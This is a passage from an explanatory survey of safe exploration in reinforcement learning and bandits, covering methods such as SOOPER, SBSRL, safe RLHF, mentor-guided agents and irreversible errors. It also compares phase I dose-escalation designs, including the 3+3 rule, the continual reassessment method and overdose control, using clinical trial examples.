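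*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data. The method generates many random curves that fit the results so far, calculates their norms and takes one of the highest as B. The paper proves that with 93 such curves, B is at least the true norm with probability 95%, and this statement holds with 95% confidence. The proof assumes that the true curve's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated curves. If the real system has a cliff in the untested region, and few of the generated curves have one, B will be too small. The method worked on simulated robots and a real pendulum, but a user can't check this assumption any more than they can check a guess for B.

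The dispute is over which assumption a user can best defend. Fiedler and colleagues add that estimating a Lipschitz constant from experiments doesn't help at the start, because those experiments would also have to be safe. For a machine with well-understood physics, LoSBO's assumptions seem easier to justify. All of these methods would still need outside evidence about how sharply a new drug's harm can rise from one dose to the next.

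SafeOpt can also test any setting it considers safe, in any order, but an agent in an MDP has to travel through other states to get anywhere. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) therefore lets the agent enter a state only if the state is safe and the agent can reach it through safe states and get back. The algorithm needs a Lipschitz constant but no norm. On maps of Martian terrain, it found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, with no violations. The agent knew in advance where each action would take it, which doctors generally don't know about their own actions.

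### SOOPER and the safe fallback

When the effects of actions are also unknown, a policy already known to be safe can replace SafeOpt's safe starting point. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, ICLR 2026) develops this idea into an algorithm called SOOPER. Its prior policy is a cautious way of acting, such as a standard dosing protocol, that comes from a simulator or old records. The algorithm also learns a model that predicts how each action changes the patient's state and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

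In the blood-pressure example, the program makes a running cost check before every dose.

1. The new policy proposes a dose.
2. The program forecasts the cost of giving this dose and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. It adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain, so the forecast is pessimistic.
3. It adds the forecast to the cost so far.
4. If the total is below the budget d, the patient gets the proposed dose. Otherwise the prior policy chooses the dose.

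Suppose a patient has already had 2 minutes of low pressure, and the pessimistic forecast for a higher dose is 4 more. The total of 6 exceeds the budget of 5, so the prior policy takes over. After more patients, the model may be less uncertain and the forecast may fall to 2.5, in which case the higher dose passes the check. At every step, the program accepts a new action only if it could still afford to hand over to the prior policy afterwards. (The full version discounts later costs.)

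The program improves its policy by practising on simulated patients in the learned model, where a bad dose harms no one. A simulated episode ends as soon as the running check would fail, and the program then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from that point. If the estimate for the standard protocol is 20, a plan that fails the check earns 20 from there, so the program learns to prefer a safe alternative that would earn 30. Ending episodes this way turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that standard reinforcement-learning methods can solve. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain encourages exploration.

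Wendl and colleagues prove two theorems. One is that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. The other is that regret after N episodes, measured against the best policy that meets the limit, is at most of the order of

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ, the maximum information gain, measures how much there is to learn about the system. Regret per episode shrinks to zero if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N, which holds for very smooth systems but not for all rough ones. Many earlier safe methods spent a separate phase exploring without regard to reward, so their guarantees covered only the policy at the end.

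The theorems share four assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The effects of actions, the rewards and the costs all have known Lipschitz constants.
- The function that describes the effects of actions has a known bound on its RKHS norm.
- The prior policy meets the limit under every model that is plausible at the start, and from every state its expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

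The theorem assumes a norm bound, which Fiedler and colleagues say users can't check. Its condition on the prior policy is also demanding, because a standard protocol may work well for typical patients but badly after an unusual dose has put a patient in an unusual state. Under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees convergence to the best safe policy overall, without the gap that limits SafeOpt. Once the model is accurate, switching to the prior policy would cost no more than continuing with the best policy, so the check no longer blocks that policy.

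Wendl and colleagues tested a version of SOOPER that the theorems don't cover, which replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. They ran it on five simulated control tasks, after training each prior policy in a simulator with different physics from the task itself. SOOPER met the limit throughout learning in all five, and performed at least as well as every other method that also met it. In other tests it learned from camera images, and from a prior policy trained only on two million recorded steps.

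The method was also trained on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal. Over five repetitions, the final policy earned about twice the prior policy's reward, and average costs stayed within the limit during training. This is good evidence that the method works on a fast physical machine, but much weaker evidence that it would work in medicine, because the car could start again after every attempt and hitting a tyre did little damage.

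### Checking a policy against many models

SOOPER's uncertainty penalty can make it too cautious, and designers have to tune its exploration bonus. SBSRL, which Vignola and colleagues developed, also at ETH Zurich, avoids both problems. It draws a finite number of models at random from the prior, adjusts them as data come in, and accepts a policy only if it meets the limit under all of them. Suppose four models predict that a policy will cause 6, 7, 8 and 12 minutes of low pressure, and the limit is 10. The average, 8.25, is within the limit, but SBSRL rejects the policy because one model predicts 12. Bengio and colleagues' veto on plausible harm works similarly for single actions.

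The safety proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth. SBSRL lowers the budget slightly to cover the remaining difference. To have a close model with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples M must be at least

M = ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables, B is again the bound on the norm, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With one state variable and δ at 5%, and leaving out φ, the formula gives about 270 models if B is 3 and more than 10²² if B is 10. Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and report that far fewer models are enough in practice. But a user who relies on a small number no longer has the guarantee.

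SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint. The agent maximises reward, but each policy must visit states whose total uncertainty is above a threshold. When no safe policy can meet the threshold, there is little left to learn and the algorithm stops. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is close to the best one reachable, meaning the best one connected by a continuous path of safe policies to a policy known to be safe at the start. SBSRL can therefore miss a better region for the same reason as SafeOpt. Unlike SOOPER's theorem, this one doesn't limit regret during learning.

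In two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both tasks. In three repetitions on a remote-controlled car, SBSRL improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while the average-model version had higher costs. These results support checking many models, although the car experiment again used neural networks that the proof doesn't cover.

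### Does safety slow learning?

In some problems, a safety limit hardly changes how fast regret grows. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic*, prove this for linear control, which covers systems such as a pump that holds a drug's concentration near a target. The state x (the distance from the target) and the input u (the change in the pump's rate) follow

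x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

where A and B are unknown, and the loss grows with the squares of x and u. At every step, the state and input must stay within given limits with probability at least 1 − δ.

The algorithm computes the best plan for the most favourable system that fits the data. It then mixes this plan with a controller already known to be safe, using just enough of the safe controller to guarantee that the limits are met. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret after T steps grows like √T, which is the best possible rate even without safety limits. The best earlier result for systems with several variables was T^(2/3), under limits that had to hold for every possible disturbance. Over a million steps, leaving out constants, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

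In linear control, the agent can move gradually from the known controller to the best one without crossing an unsafe region. Hutchinson and colleagues describe each plan by the variances and covariances it produces, and in that description any mixture of two safe plans is also safe. For the stimulator patient, an unsafe region was in the way, and regret grew in proportion to time.

Safety limits can also reduce performance in ways that regret doesn't measure, because regret compares the agent with the best controller that obeys the same limits. The constant in front of √T can increase steeply if the starting controller is only just safe. A limit that holds with 99% probability at each step still allows about ten violations in 1,000 steps.

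### Learning from human feedback

Language-model developers face a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. A developer may want the most helpful model that also meets a limit on harmful answers. If the model exceeds that limit during training, the people judging it can be exposed to harmful answers, and so can some users if the developer deploys the model while it is learning.

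Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a method that keeps every version within the limit, including the slightly altered copies that it runs only to find out which changes help. The method maximises

helpfulness + η × Σ ln(margin)

where each margin is the distance to one safety limit and η is a small positive number. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training pushes the model back. Cutting a margin from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the push ten times as strong. Each round of training has four steps.

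1. People judge whether answers from the current version are acceptable, which gives a cautious estimate of each margin.
2. The method makes small random changes to the model, and people compare the altered copies' answers with the originals.
3. From these comparisons it estimates which direction of change improves helpfulness and which improves safety.
4. It takes a step small enough that no margin can shrink by more than half.

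Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every version of the model stays within the limits and the final one is close to the best. The proof assumes that the starting model already meets every limit with room to spare, and that the relationship between people's judgements and the quality of the answers is known. The guarantee also requires a very large number of judgements. Halving the allowed error can multiply that number by 256, and doubling the number of adjustable parameters can multiply it by 32.

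The experiment was therefore small. It adjusted only eight parameters of Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from 2024, and used other models to simulate the human judgements. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, and no version broke the limit in any of three runs. A primal–dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its versions broke the limit. Those that stayed within it averaged 2.86. A developer who trains in private and can test for safety before release might reasonably prefer the primal–dual method and choose a version that meets the limit. The stricter method is worth the lost helpfulness when the intermediate versions could harm the people who see them. But the limit applies to the average over many answers, so a version that meets it can still give someone a harmful answer.

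## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

Most of the guarantees so far allow an agent some bad results, as long as it can continue and do better later. An irreversible error causes a loss that no later action can repair, such as a dose that destroys a patient's kidneys. The usual proofs about regret assume such errors never happen.

In a bandit problem, the proofs limit the loss from a mistake by limiting each reward. If a failed treatment loses at most one success, ten early failures lose at most ten, which hardly matters over 100,000 patients. In an MDP, the proofs usually assume either that the agent starts afresh at regular intervals or that it can get from any state to any other. Starting afresh is realistic for a hospital that treats one patient after another, because a death doesn't change the condition in which the next patient arrives, but not for a program that manages one patient's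 illness for years.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the simplest case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In a medical version, a patient can take either of two untested drugs. One cures the illness for good and the other causes permanent organ failure, but there is no way to know beforehand which is which. Over 1,000 days, the choice on day one determines whether the patient has 999 good days or none.

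If a program picks the first drug with probability p, it loses an expected 999(1 − p) days when the first drug is the cure, and 999p days when the second one is. Whatever p is, at least one of these figures is 499.5 or more. This regret grows roughly in proportion to the number of days. The program can learn only by trying a drug, and the first try settles the outcome. A hospital could use the result to treat its next patient, but to help this patient, the program needs information from another source.

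Many definitions of regret compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state, so they leave out the lasting loss from a mistake that cannot be undone. Suppose the program picks the wrong drug and the patient's organs fail. The program loses 999 days compared with a doctor who started with the same patient and picked the cure. But every drug is now equally useless, so under these definitions its regret from day two onwards is zero. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, acknowledged that their own definition has this flaw, since an agent that walked into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, adds that algorithms with low regret in this sense typically fall into every trap they come across, because they keep exploring at random.

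### An agent that has to try everything

Even this forgiving standard is dangerous to aim for, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove. Asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter defined, requires that over time

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

where h is the agent's history so far, V(h) is the discounted reward it can expect from now on, and V*(h) is the most that any policy could expect from the same position. In the strong version the gap itself must vanish, and in the weak version only its average over time.

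The theorem covers agents that meet this standard in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It also assumes that the real world has no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward for ever. Under these assumptions, the agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, where "incapacitated" means that it no longer has recurring opportunities to destroy itself. The argument for the strong version runs as follows.

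1. Suppose the agent will try some risky plan only ten times in its life, although the opportunity keeps coming up.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one until the eleventh attempt, which brings maximal reward for ever. This world is computable, and it fits everything the agent will ever see.
3. In the second world the agent never makes the eleventh attempt, so it stays well below the best possible reward. This contradicts the assumption that it becomes optimal in every computable world.
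4. The agent must therefore try every such plan over and over, without limit.
5. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and under 1% after 500.

The "no heaven" assumption matters in step 3 because an agent that already had maximal reward forever would lose nothing by ignoring the eleventh attempt.

The theorem applies to a version of Thompson sampling designed for general environments, but not to an agent that accepts it may miss something. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, so he never ruled it out. An agent that maximises expected reward under a prior can also stop exploring, just as an agent using the Gittins index can abandon a treatment for good. In an example from the paper, such a reward-maximising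 agent initially considers an unproven action worth testing. After a failed test at step 100, the probability that the action will never yield a reward is 102/103, and the agent gives up on it.

The result gives no timescale, and "incapacitated" includes some harmless cases. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself. But when an agent can do real damage, the result is a good reason for designers to settle for one that isn't optimal in every possible world.

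### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it if it can ask someone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can consult a mentor at any step, and the mentor shows it what they would do. The payoff μ(t) is the chance of getting through step t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise

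μ(1) × μ(2) × … × μ(T)

which is its chance of getting through all T steps. As in Bengio and colleagues' game, small risks add up. If each of 1,000 decisions is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through them all is only 37%.

Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The researchers want this regret to shrink towards zero as T grows, and the agent to ask the mentor on a smaller and smaller share of steps. The agent never observes the payoffs, because a hospital can see whether a patient died but not how likely the death was.

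In general, no agent can achieve both aims. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, such as narrow bands of patient age. In each band, one of two drugs is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the right drug in one band doesn't help the agent choose in another. Suppose there are 10,000 bands, and the agent makes a million decisions and can ask the mentor 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 bands and guesses wrong in about half of them. With the risks used in the proof, a wrong guess causes a catastrophe only about once in 40,000 times. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

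A positive result therefore needs two main assumptions. One is that the mentor follows a fairly simple kind of rule, such as "give the drug if kidney function is above some level", and that the agent knows which kind. The other, local generalisation, is that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Using the mentor's action from situation s′ in situation s lowers the chance of safety by at most

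L × (distance from s to s′)

for some constant L. For example, if the mentor has dealt with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same action should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, this fails unless the measure of distance treats the two spots as very different.

The agent then handles each step as follows.

1. A standard learning algorithm, trained on the mentor's past answers, proposes an action.
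2. The agent finds the most similar recorded case in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action.
3. If that case is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and records the case.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. It also asks about a random sample of steps, familiar or not, to keep training the learning algorithm.

The learning algorithm limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the threshold limits how much risk each departure can add. With the settings in the 2025 paper, one feature per situation and a million decisions, there are about 32 departures, and each adds at most about 0.001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 3%. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which could raise them considerably.

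### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 paper left open whether such an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and acts alone, so regret includes the reward the agent loses on every step it spends in a trap. Their proof splits regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. A departure that leads to a trap can lose at most the reward from the rest of the run, so a 3% added risk over a million steps lowers expected reward by at most about 30,000 steps' worth.

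In general, if n numbers describe each situation, both regret and the number of questions grow roughly like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The power is below one, so average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both shrink to zero. But the power approaches one quickly as n rises, because the agent needs a recorded case near every situation it might meet. The table again leaves out constants and logarithms.

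| Features per situation, n | Questions in a million decisions | Decisions needed before only 1% bring a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 316,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

A patient's record easily has more than ten relevant features, so for medicine the theorem proves that the approach is possible but doesn't provide a usable design. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar cases, and no one has built such a detector. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with past records could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

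### Doing better than the mentor

Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor. With Kosoy's earlier method, delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can do better than its adviser. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. An adviser who chose at random among safe treatments would meet both conditions.

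The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls too low. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. If not, the adviser chooses the action.

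With a discount factor of 0.9999, which makes the whole future count as much as 10,000 present steps, regret is on the order of 1,000 and the adviser has to step in about ten times. These figures leave out a factor that becomes more than 30 times as large when there are ten times as many hypotheses. The method also needs a finite number of states, but no two real patients are ever in exactly the same state.

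Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for worlds without that restriction. It hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over falls to zero. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over on about 7% of steps and scored higher than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but the proof does not rule out Mentee walking into a trap it wrongly believes is safe.

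### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to close that gap. Like Bengio and colleagues' veto, their agent considers the worst case among its more probable theories, but it does so to choose a whole policy. It adds theories in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, then picks the policy with the best worst case among them. Suppose a theory with 97% probability implies that a new drug is better than standard care, and one with 3% implies that the drug is fatal. With β at 0.95, the agent ignores the second theory and gives the drug. With β at 0.99, it considers both and gives standard care.

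The agent hands control to its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this worst case, or when every action has a worst case of zero. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes, on its own initiative, any event that has not happened before.

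The proof gives the true theory a twin that makes identical predictions until the event happens, after which reward is zero for ever. While the event has never happened, no data can separate the two, so the twin's probability stays a fixed fraction c of the true theory's. If β is high enough, the twin remains among the theories the agent considers. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst case of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks. The chance that this protection fails is at most

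(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true theory. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, keeping this below 5% requires β to be at least 0.9999995.

This covers disasters that nobody has thought of or could define, as long as they aren't too complex for the agent's theories to represent. But it applies equally to good events that have never happened before, so a highly pessimistic agent would leave the first use of a new drug to the mentor. The calculation is also far too large for any realistic set of theories, though Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations would keep some of the benefit.

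### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent with no mentor. At each step, the agent either abstains or commits, which means following a policy that works well in familiar situations. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

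If a mistake cannot be undone, one careless attempt can make expected regret infinite. Suppose committing earns 1 − L × (distance from familiar ground), and extreme situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite. An agent that always commits on its first step, as many bandit algorithms do to try every option once, has an infinite expected loss on that step.

Caution doesn't always help either. Suppose there are 1,000 decisions, every situation is 1,000 units from any familiar one, and L is 1. Committing might always earn 1, or it might always lose 999. Committing even once risks losing 999, and never committing may forgo 1,000 over the 1,000 decisions. No rule can guarantee low regret here, just as in the Heaven or Hell problem.

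Liaw and Plaut's algorithm can learn when most situations are closer to familiar ground. It abstains whenever a situation is more than about ln T units away, where T is the number of decisions. For a million decisions, that limit is about 13.8 units. Within that distance, it divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the evidence shows that doing so causes harm. For any fixed distribution of independent situations, average regret shrinks to zero. In their simulations of up to 500,000 decisions, a standard upper-confidence-bound rule did badly when extreme situations were common, while their algorithm avoided those losses by abstaining.

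The guarantee is weak for problems of realistic size. With one feature and a million decisions, the main term of the bound is about 1.9 million before constants, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million. The algorithm also needs to know L. In medicine, doing nothing is often unsafe. A patient with sepsis may die while a program abstains from treating them, so abstaining does not earn 0 in that case.

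### Can a doctor or teacher be the mentor?

The proofs about mentors assume a mentor who answers at once, never tires and costs nothing. In Cohen and colleagues' test, the mentor was a program that had the location of every trap. A doctor or teacher falls short of these mentors in several ways, some much more important than others.

The workload depends mostly on step 5 of Plaut and colleagues' rule. With two features and a million decisions, the random checks require about 100,000 questions and the unfamiliar cases about 10,000, again ignoring constants. At two minutes each, answering them would take a doctor about 3,700 hours, or two years of full-time work. With ten features, the random checks alone would take about ten years. Liaw and Plaut point out that giving every AI system its own human supervisor may become impractical as the number of systems grows.

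Delay matters less for the random checks, because in a familiar case the agent carries out its own proposal whatever the answer. The proof assumes an immediate answer there too, but a doctor could probably go through those questions in batches. In an unfamiliar case, the agent needs something safe to do while it waits, such as falling back on a prior policy. An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 12 decisions while a doctor takes an hour to reply. Waiting is easier in teaching, since a student can usually do revision exercises until the next day.

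The mentor's own errors are a more serious problem. If one in 100,000 of a doctor's decisions is fatal, the doctor would almost certainly cause a death over a million decisions, so a guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as the doctor offers very little protection. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use AI.

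A tired mentor's errors do more harm because the agent learns from them. Plaut and colleagues assume the mentor follows a fixed rule, but a doctor may give a different answer at four in the morning. The agent would record that answer and then consider similar patients familiar. Kosoy's method is even more sensitive to such errors, because it takes anything the adviser does as proof of safety. If a tired doctor once prescribes a lethal dose, the agent discards every hypothesis under which that dose is lethal.

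A hospital could save time by having the doctor approve or reject the agent's proposals instead of choosing each treatment. But Cohen and Hutter warn that a person who would never stumble on a complicated and harmful sequence of actions might still fail to see the harm when a machine proposes it. For example, a doctor who would never think of an unusual combination of five drugs might approve it if each drug looked reasonable on its own. Having the doctor choose the treatment avoids this problem.

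## How are new doses tried on people?

When doctors first give a drug to a person, they have no mentor to consult, because nobody has done it before. They have animal results, but these can mislead, so they start with a dose that is almost certainly too low, raise it in steps, and stop when it does too much harm. Doctors were running phase I trials, the first stage of testing in people, this way long before computer scientists had a name for this kind of exploration.

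Many phase I trials enrol healthy volunteers, but cancer trials usually enrol patients who have run out of other treatments. A dose that is too low can also harm these patients, because they may spend their remaining time on a treatment that can't help them.

A dose-limiting toxicity is a side effect serious enough to stop doctors from raising the dose. The team defines it before the trial, often as any severe reaction in the first few weeks of treatment. The maximum tolerated dose is the highest dose at which the share of patients with such a reaction stays within a set limit, usually between 20% and 35%. Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012) note in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* that in North America the term means the dose recommended for the next trial, while elsewhere it means the dose one step above that. The North American meaning applies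 here.

### The 3+3 rule

The most common design in cancer trials has been the 3+3 rule, which needs no statistics.

1. Give three patients the current dose.
2. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, give the next three patients the next dose up.
3. If one does, give three more patients the same dose, and go up only if none of them has one.
4. If two or more of the three or six patients have one, stop. The dose below is the maximum tolerated dose.

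*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) describes a stomach-cancer trial that raised the dose of a drug in steps of 250 mg. One of the first three patients at 500 mg had a toxicity and the next three did not, so the trial moved on to 750 mg. Two patients had toxicities at that dose, and the doctors settled on 500 mg.

If a dose causes a dose-limiting toxicity in a fraction p of patients, the chance that it passes is

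(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

Under the 3+3 rule, a dose that harms 20% of patients fails 29% of the time, even though most targets would allow it, and a dose that harms half of them passes 17% of the time. The rule has no target rate of harm, and each decision uses only the results at the current dose. Burnett and colleagues call such rules "seriously flawed", although they grant that the 3+3 takes no time to design and that doctors know it well.

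### The continual reassessment method

The continual reassessment method, introduced in 1990, uses the results from every dose to estimate the risk at each one. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a trial of a leukaemia drug, semi-synthetic homoharringtonine. The trial had five possible doses, from 0.5 to 6 mg a day per square metre of body surface, and a target risk of 33%.

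The doctors first guessed the risk at each dose. These guesses form the skeleton, and here they were 5%, 10%, 15%, 33% and 50%, based on experience with a related drug in China. A model with one unknown, the slope a, then links the doses:

risk at dose i = exp(3 + a·dᵢ) / (1 + exp(3 + a·dᵢ))

Each dᵢ is a negative number chosen so that a slope of 1 reproduces the skeleton. The top dose has a dᵢ of −3, which gives a risk of exp(0) / (1 + exp(0)), or 50%. A higher slope means a lower risk at every dose. The slope had an exponential prior with a mean of 1.

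The first three patients took 0.5 mg, and none had a dose-limiting toxicity. The update then runs as follows.

1. Multiply the prior for each slope by the chance of seeing no toxicity in three patients if that slope were true, which is (1 − risk at 0.5 mg)³.
2. Rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The average slope rises from 1 to 1.70.
3. Put 1.70 into the formula. For the top dose, 3 − 3 × 1.70 is −2.1, so the estimated risk falls from 50% to 11%.
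4. Choose the dose with an estimated risk closest to 33%. Every estimate is now well below that, so the choice is the top dose, 6 mg.

That is twelve times the dose the three patients had taken. The doctors refused to give it and gave the next three patients 3 mg, and one had a toxicity. The same calculation then lowers the slope to 0.93 and gives a dose of 5 mg, which the trial's model recommended.

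| Dose (mg/m² a day) | Skeleton | After 0 of 3 at 0.5 mg | After 1 of 3 at 3 mg | End of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.1% | 7% | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.3% | 14% | 12% |
| 3 | 15% | 0.6% | 19% | 17% |
| 5 | 33% | 3.5% | 39% | 36% |
| 6 | 50% | 11% | 55% | 53% |

One patient's reaction raised the estimated risk at 5 mg from 3.5% to 39%. Three good results at the lowest dose had seemed informative about the highest dose only because the model assumes a fixed shape for the whole curve. Using a single average slope also hides uncertainty. After the first three patients, it gives a risk of 11% at the top dose, while averaging the risk itself over all plausible slopes gives 28%, although 6 mg would still have been chosen.

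Twelve patients then took 5 mg, and four of them had toxicities. The doctors chose 5 mg as the maximum tolerated dose. Wheeler and colleagues calculate that the 3+3 rule would have put nine patients on lower doses, instead of six, and no more than six on the final dose.

Teams now usually add safeguards. They don't skip untested doses, so the second group in this trial would have received 1 mg. Many also forbid raising the dose straight after a toxic reaction, and stop a trial if even the lowest dose is very probably too toxic. A committee of doctors and researchers can overrule the model at any point.

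The method can also save patients from long runs of useless doses. A trial of rViscumin, a drug for solid tumours, started at 10 ng/kg, 1% of the dose that dogs had tolerated. Doctors treated one patient at a time until the eleventh had a toxicity at 4,000 ng/kg, and after that the model guided the dosing. They later reclassified that reaction because it had cleared up the same day, and re-estimated all the risks. The final dose was 5,600 ng/kg, and it would have been lower without the reclassification. Three of the 37 patients had toxicities. The 3+3 rule would have put at least 36 patients on doses below the final one. The estimated risk of toxicity at the final dose was 16%, but the confidence interval ran from 6% to 44%.

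### Capping the risk of an overdose

Choosing the dose closest to the target treats an overdose as no worse than an underdose. Escalation with overdose control treats it as worse. It allows a dose only if

P(risk at that dose > limit, given the data) < 25%

and gives the next patients the highest dose that passes.

With the leukaemia trial's model and a limit of 33%, the probability of exceeding the limit after the first three patients is 12% for 3 mg, 25.3% for 5 mg and 40% for 6 mg. Under the cap, the choice would have been 3 mg, which the doctors chose on their own judgement. But the trial's prior gives a 46% chance that even the lowest dose exceeds the limit, so the cap would have prevented the trial from starting. The harm rule with a flat prior had the same problem.

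Burnett and colleagues describe a trial of ceritinib, a lung-cancer drug, that used this cap. Nineteen patients received doses from 300 to 750 mg, and two had toxicities. The doctors chose 750 mg, where the probability that the risk of toxicity exceeded 33% was 7.3%. Overdose control may leave more patients on doses too low to help them. Some teams start with a strict cap and relax it as data come in.

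Different designs can select different doses from the same data. *A hybrid design for dose-finding oncology clinical trials* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which one of five patients had a toxicity at the fifth dose level and two of six did at the sixth. The 3+3 rule selects the fifth level. Two designs whose decisions come from a table prepared before the trial, including the popular Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), stay at the sixth. The model with overdose control, which the trial used, selected a dose in between. Liao and colleagues consider the sixth level too toxic, but they estimated its risk of toxicity at 35.5%, against a limit of 33%. With only 17 patients in the trial, that difference is far too small to show which design was right.

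### Do the models protect patients?

Most of the evidence for model-based designs comes from simulations, but Le Tourneau and colleagues examined 84 real first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs, which act on particular molecules in the tumour. An average of 9 patients per trial took doses above the maximum tolerated dose under the 3+3 rule, compared with 4 under a modified continual reassessment method. The average numbers who took doses below it were similar, at 20 and 23 respectively.

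Only six of the 84 trials used the model, though, and Le Tourneau and colleagues call their conclusions hypothesis-generating. The drugs also differed. The final dose averaged 30 times the starting dose in the model-based trials and 9 times in the 3+3 trials. The researchers think teams probably chose bolder designs for drugs that had looked safer in animals, so some of the gap may reflect the drugs rather than the designs.

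A second review of real trials, by Van Brummelen and colleagues (2016), covered 172 articles and found hardly any difference in harm between model-based and rule-based designs. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Session 1B Slides* (2024) summarise the results. Dose-limiting toxicities affected 13% of patients under model-based designs and 14% under rule-based ones. The model-based trials were ten months shorter and put fewer patients on low doses, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

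Replaying one trial under several designs lets them be compared without differences between drugs affecting the result. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2016) did this in *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology*, using patient records from a trial of AZD3514, a prostate-cancer drug. They counted moderate or worse nausea and vomiting as dose-limiting. By that definition, the right dose was 1,000 mg once a day, because it caused toxicity in one of six patients and the next dose up caused it in three of six.

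The model found the right dose with all six skeletons tested, as did the 3+3 rule. The rule used 18 patients and put six on a dose that was too toxic. The model used 10 to 15 patients and put none on the toxic dose with one skeleton, two with another and five with each of the other four. With those four skeletons, the model gave a fifth patient the toxic dose after two of the first four had reacted badly to it.

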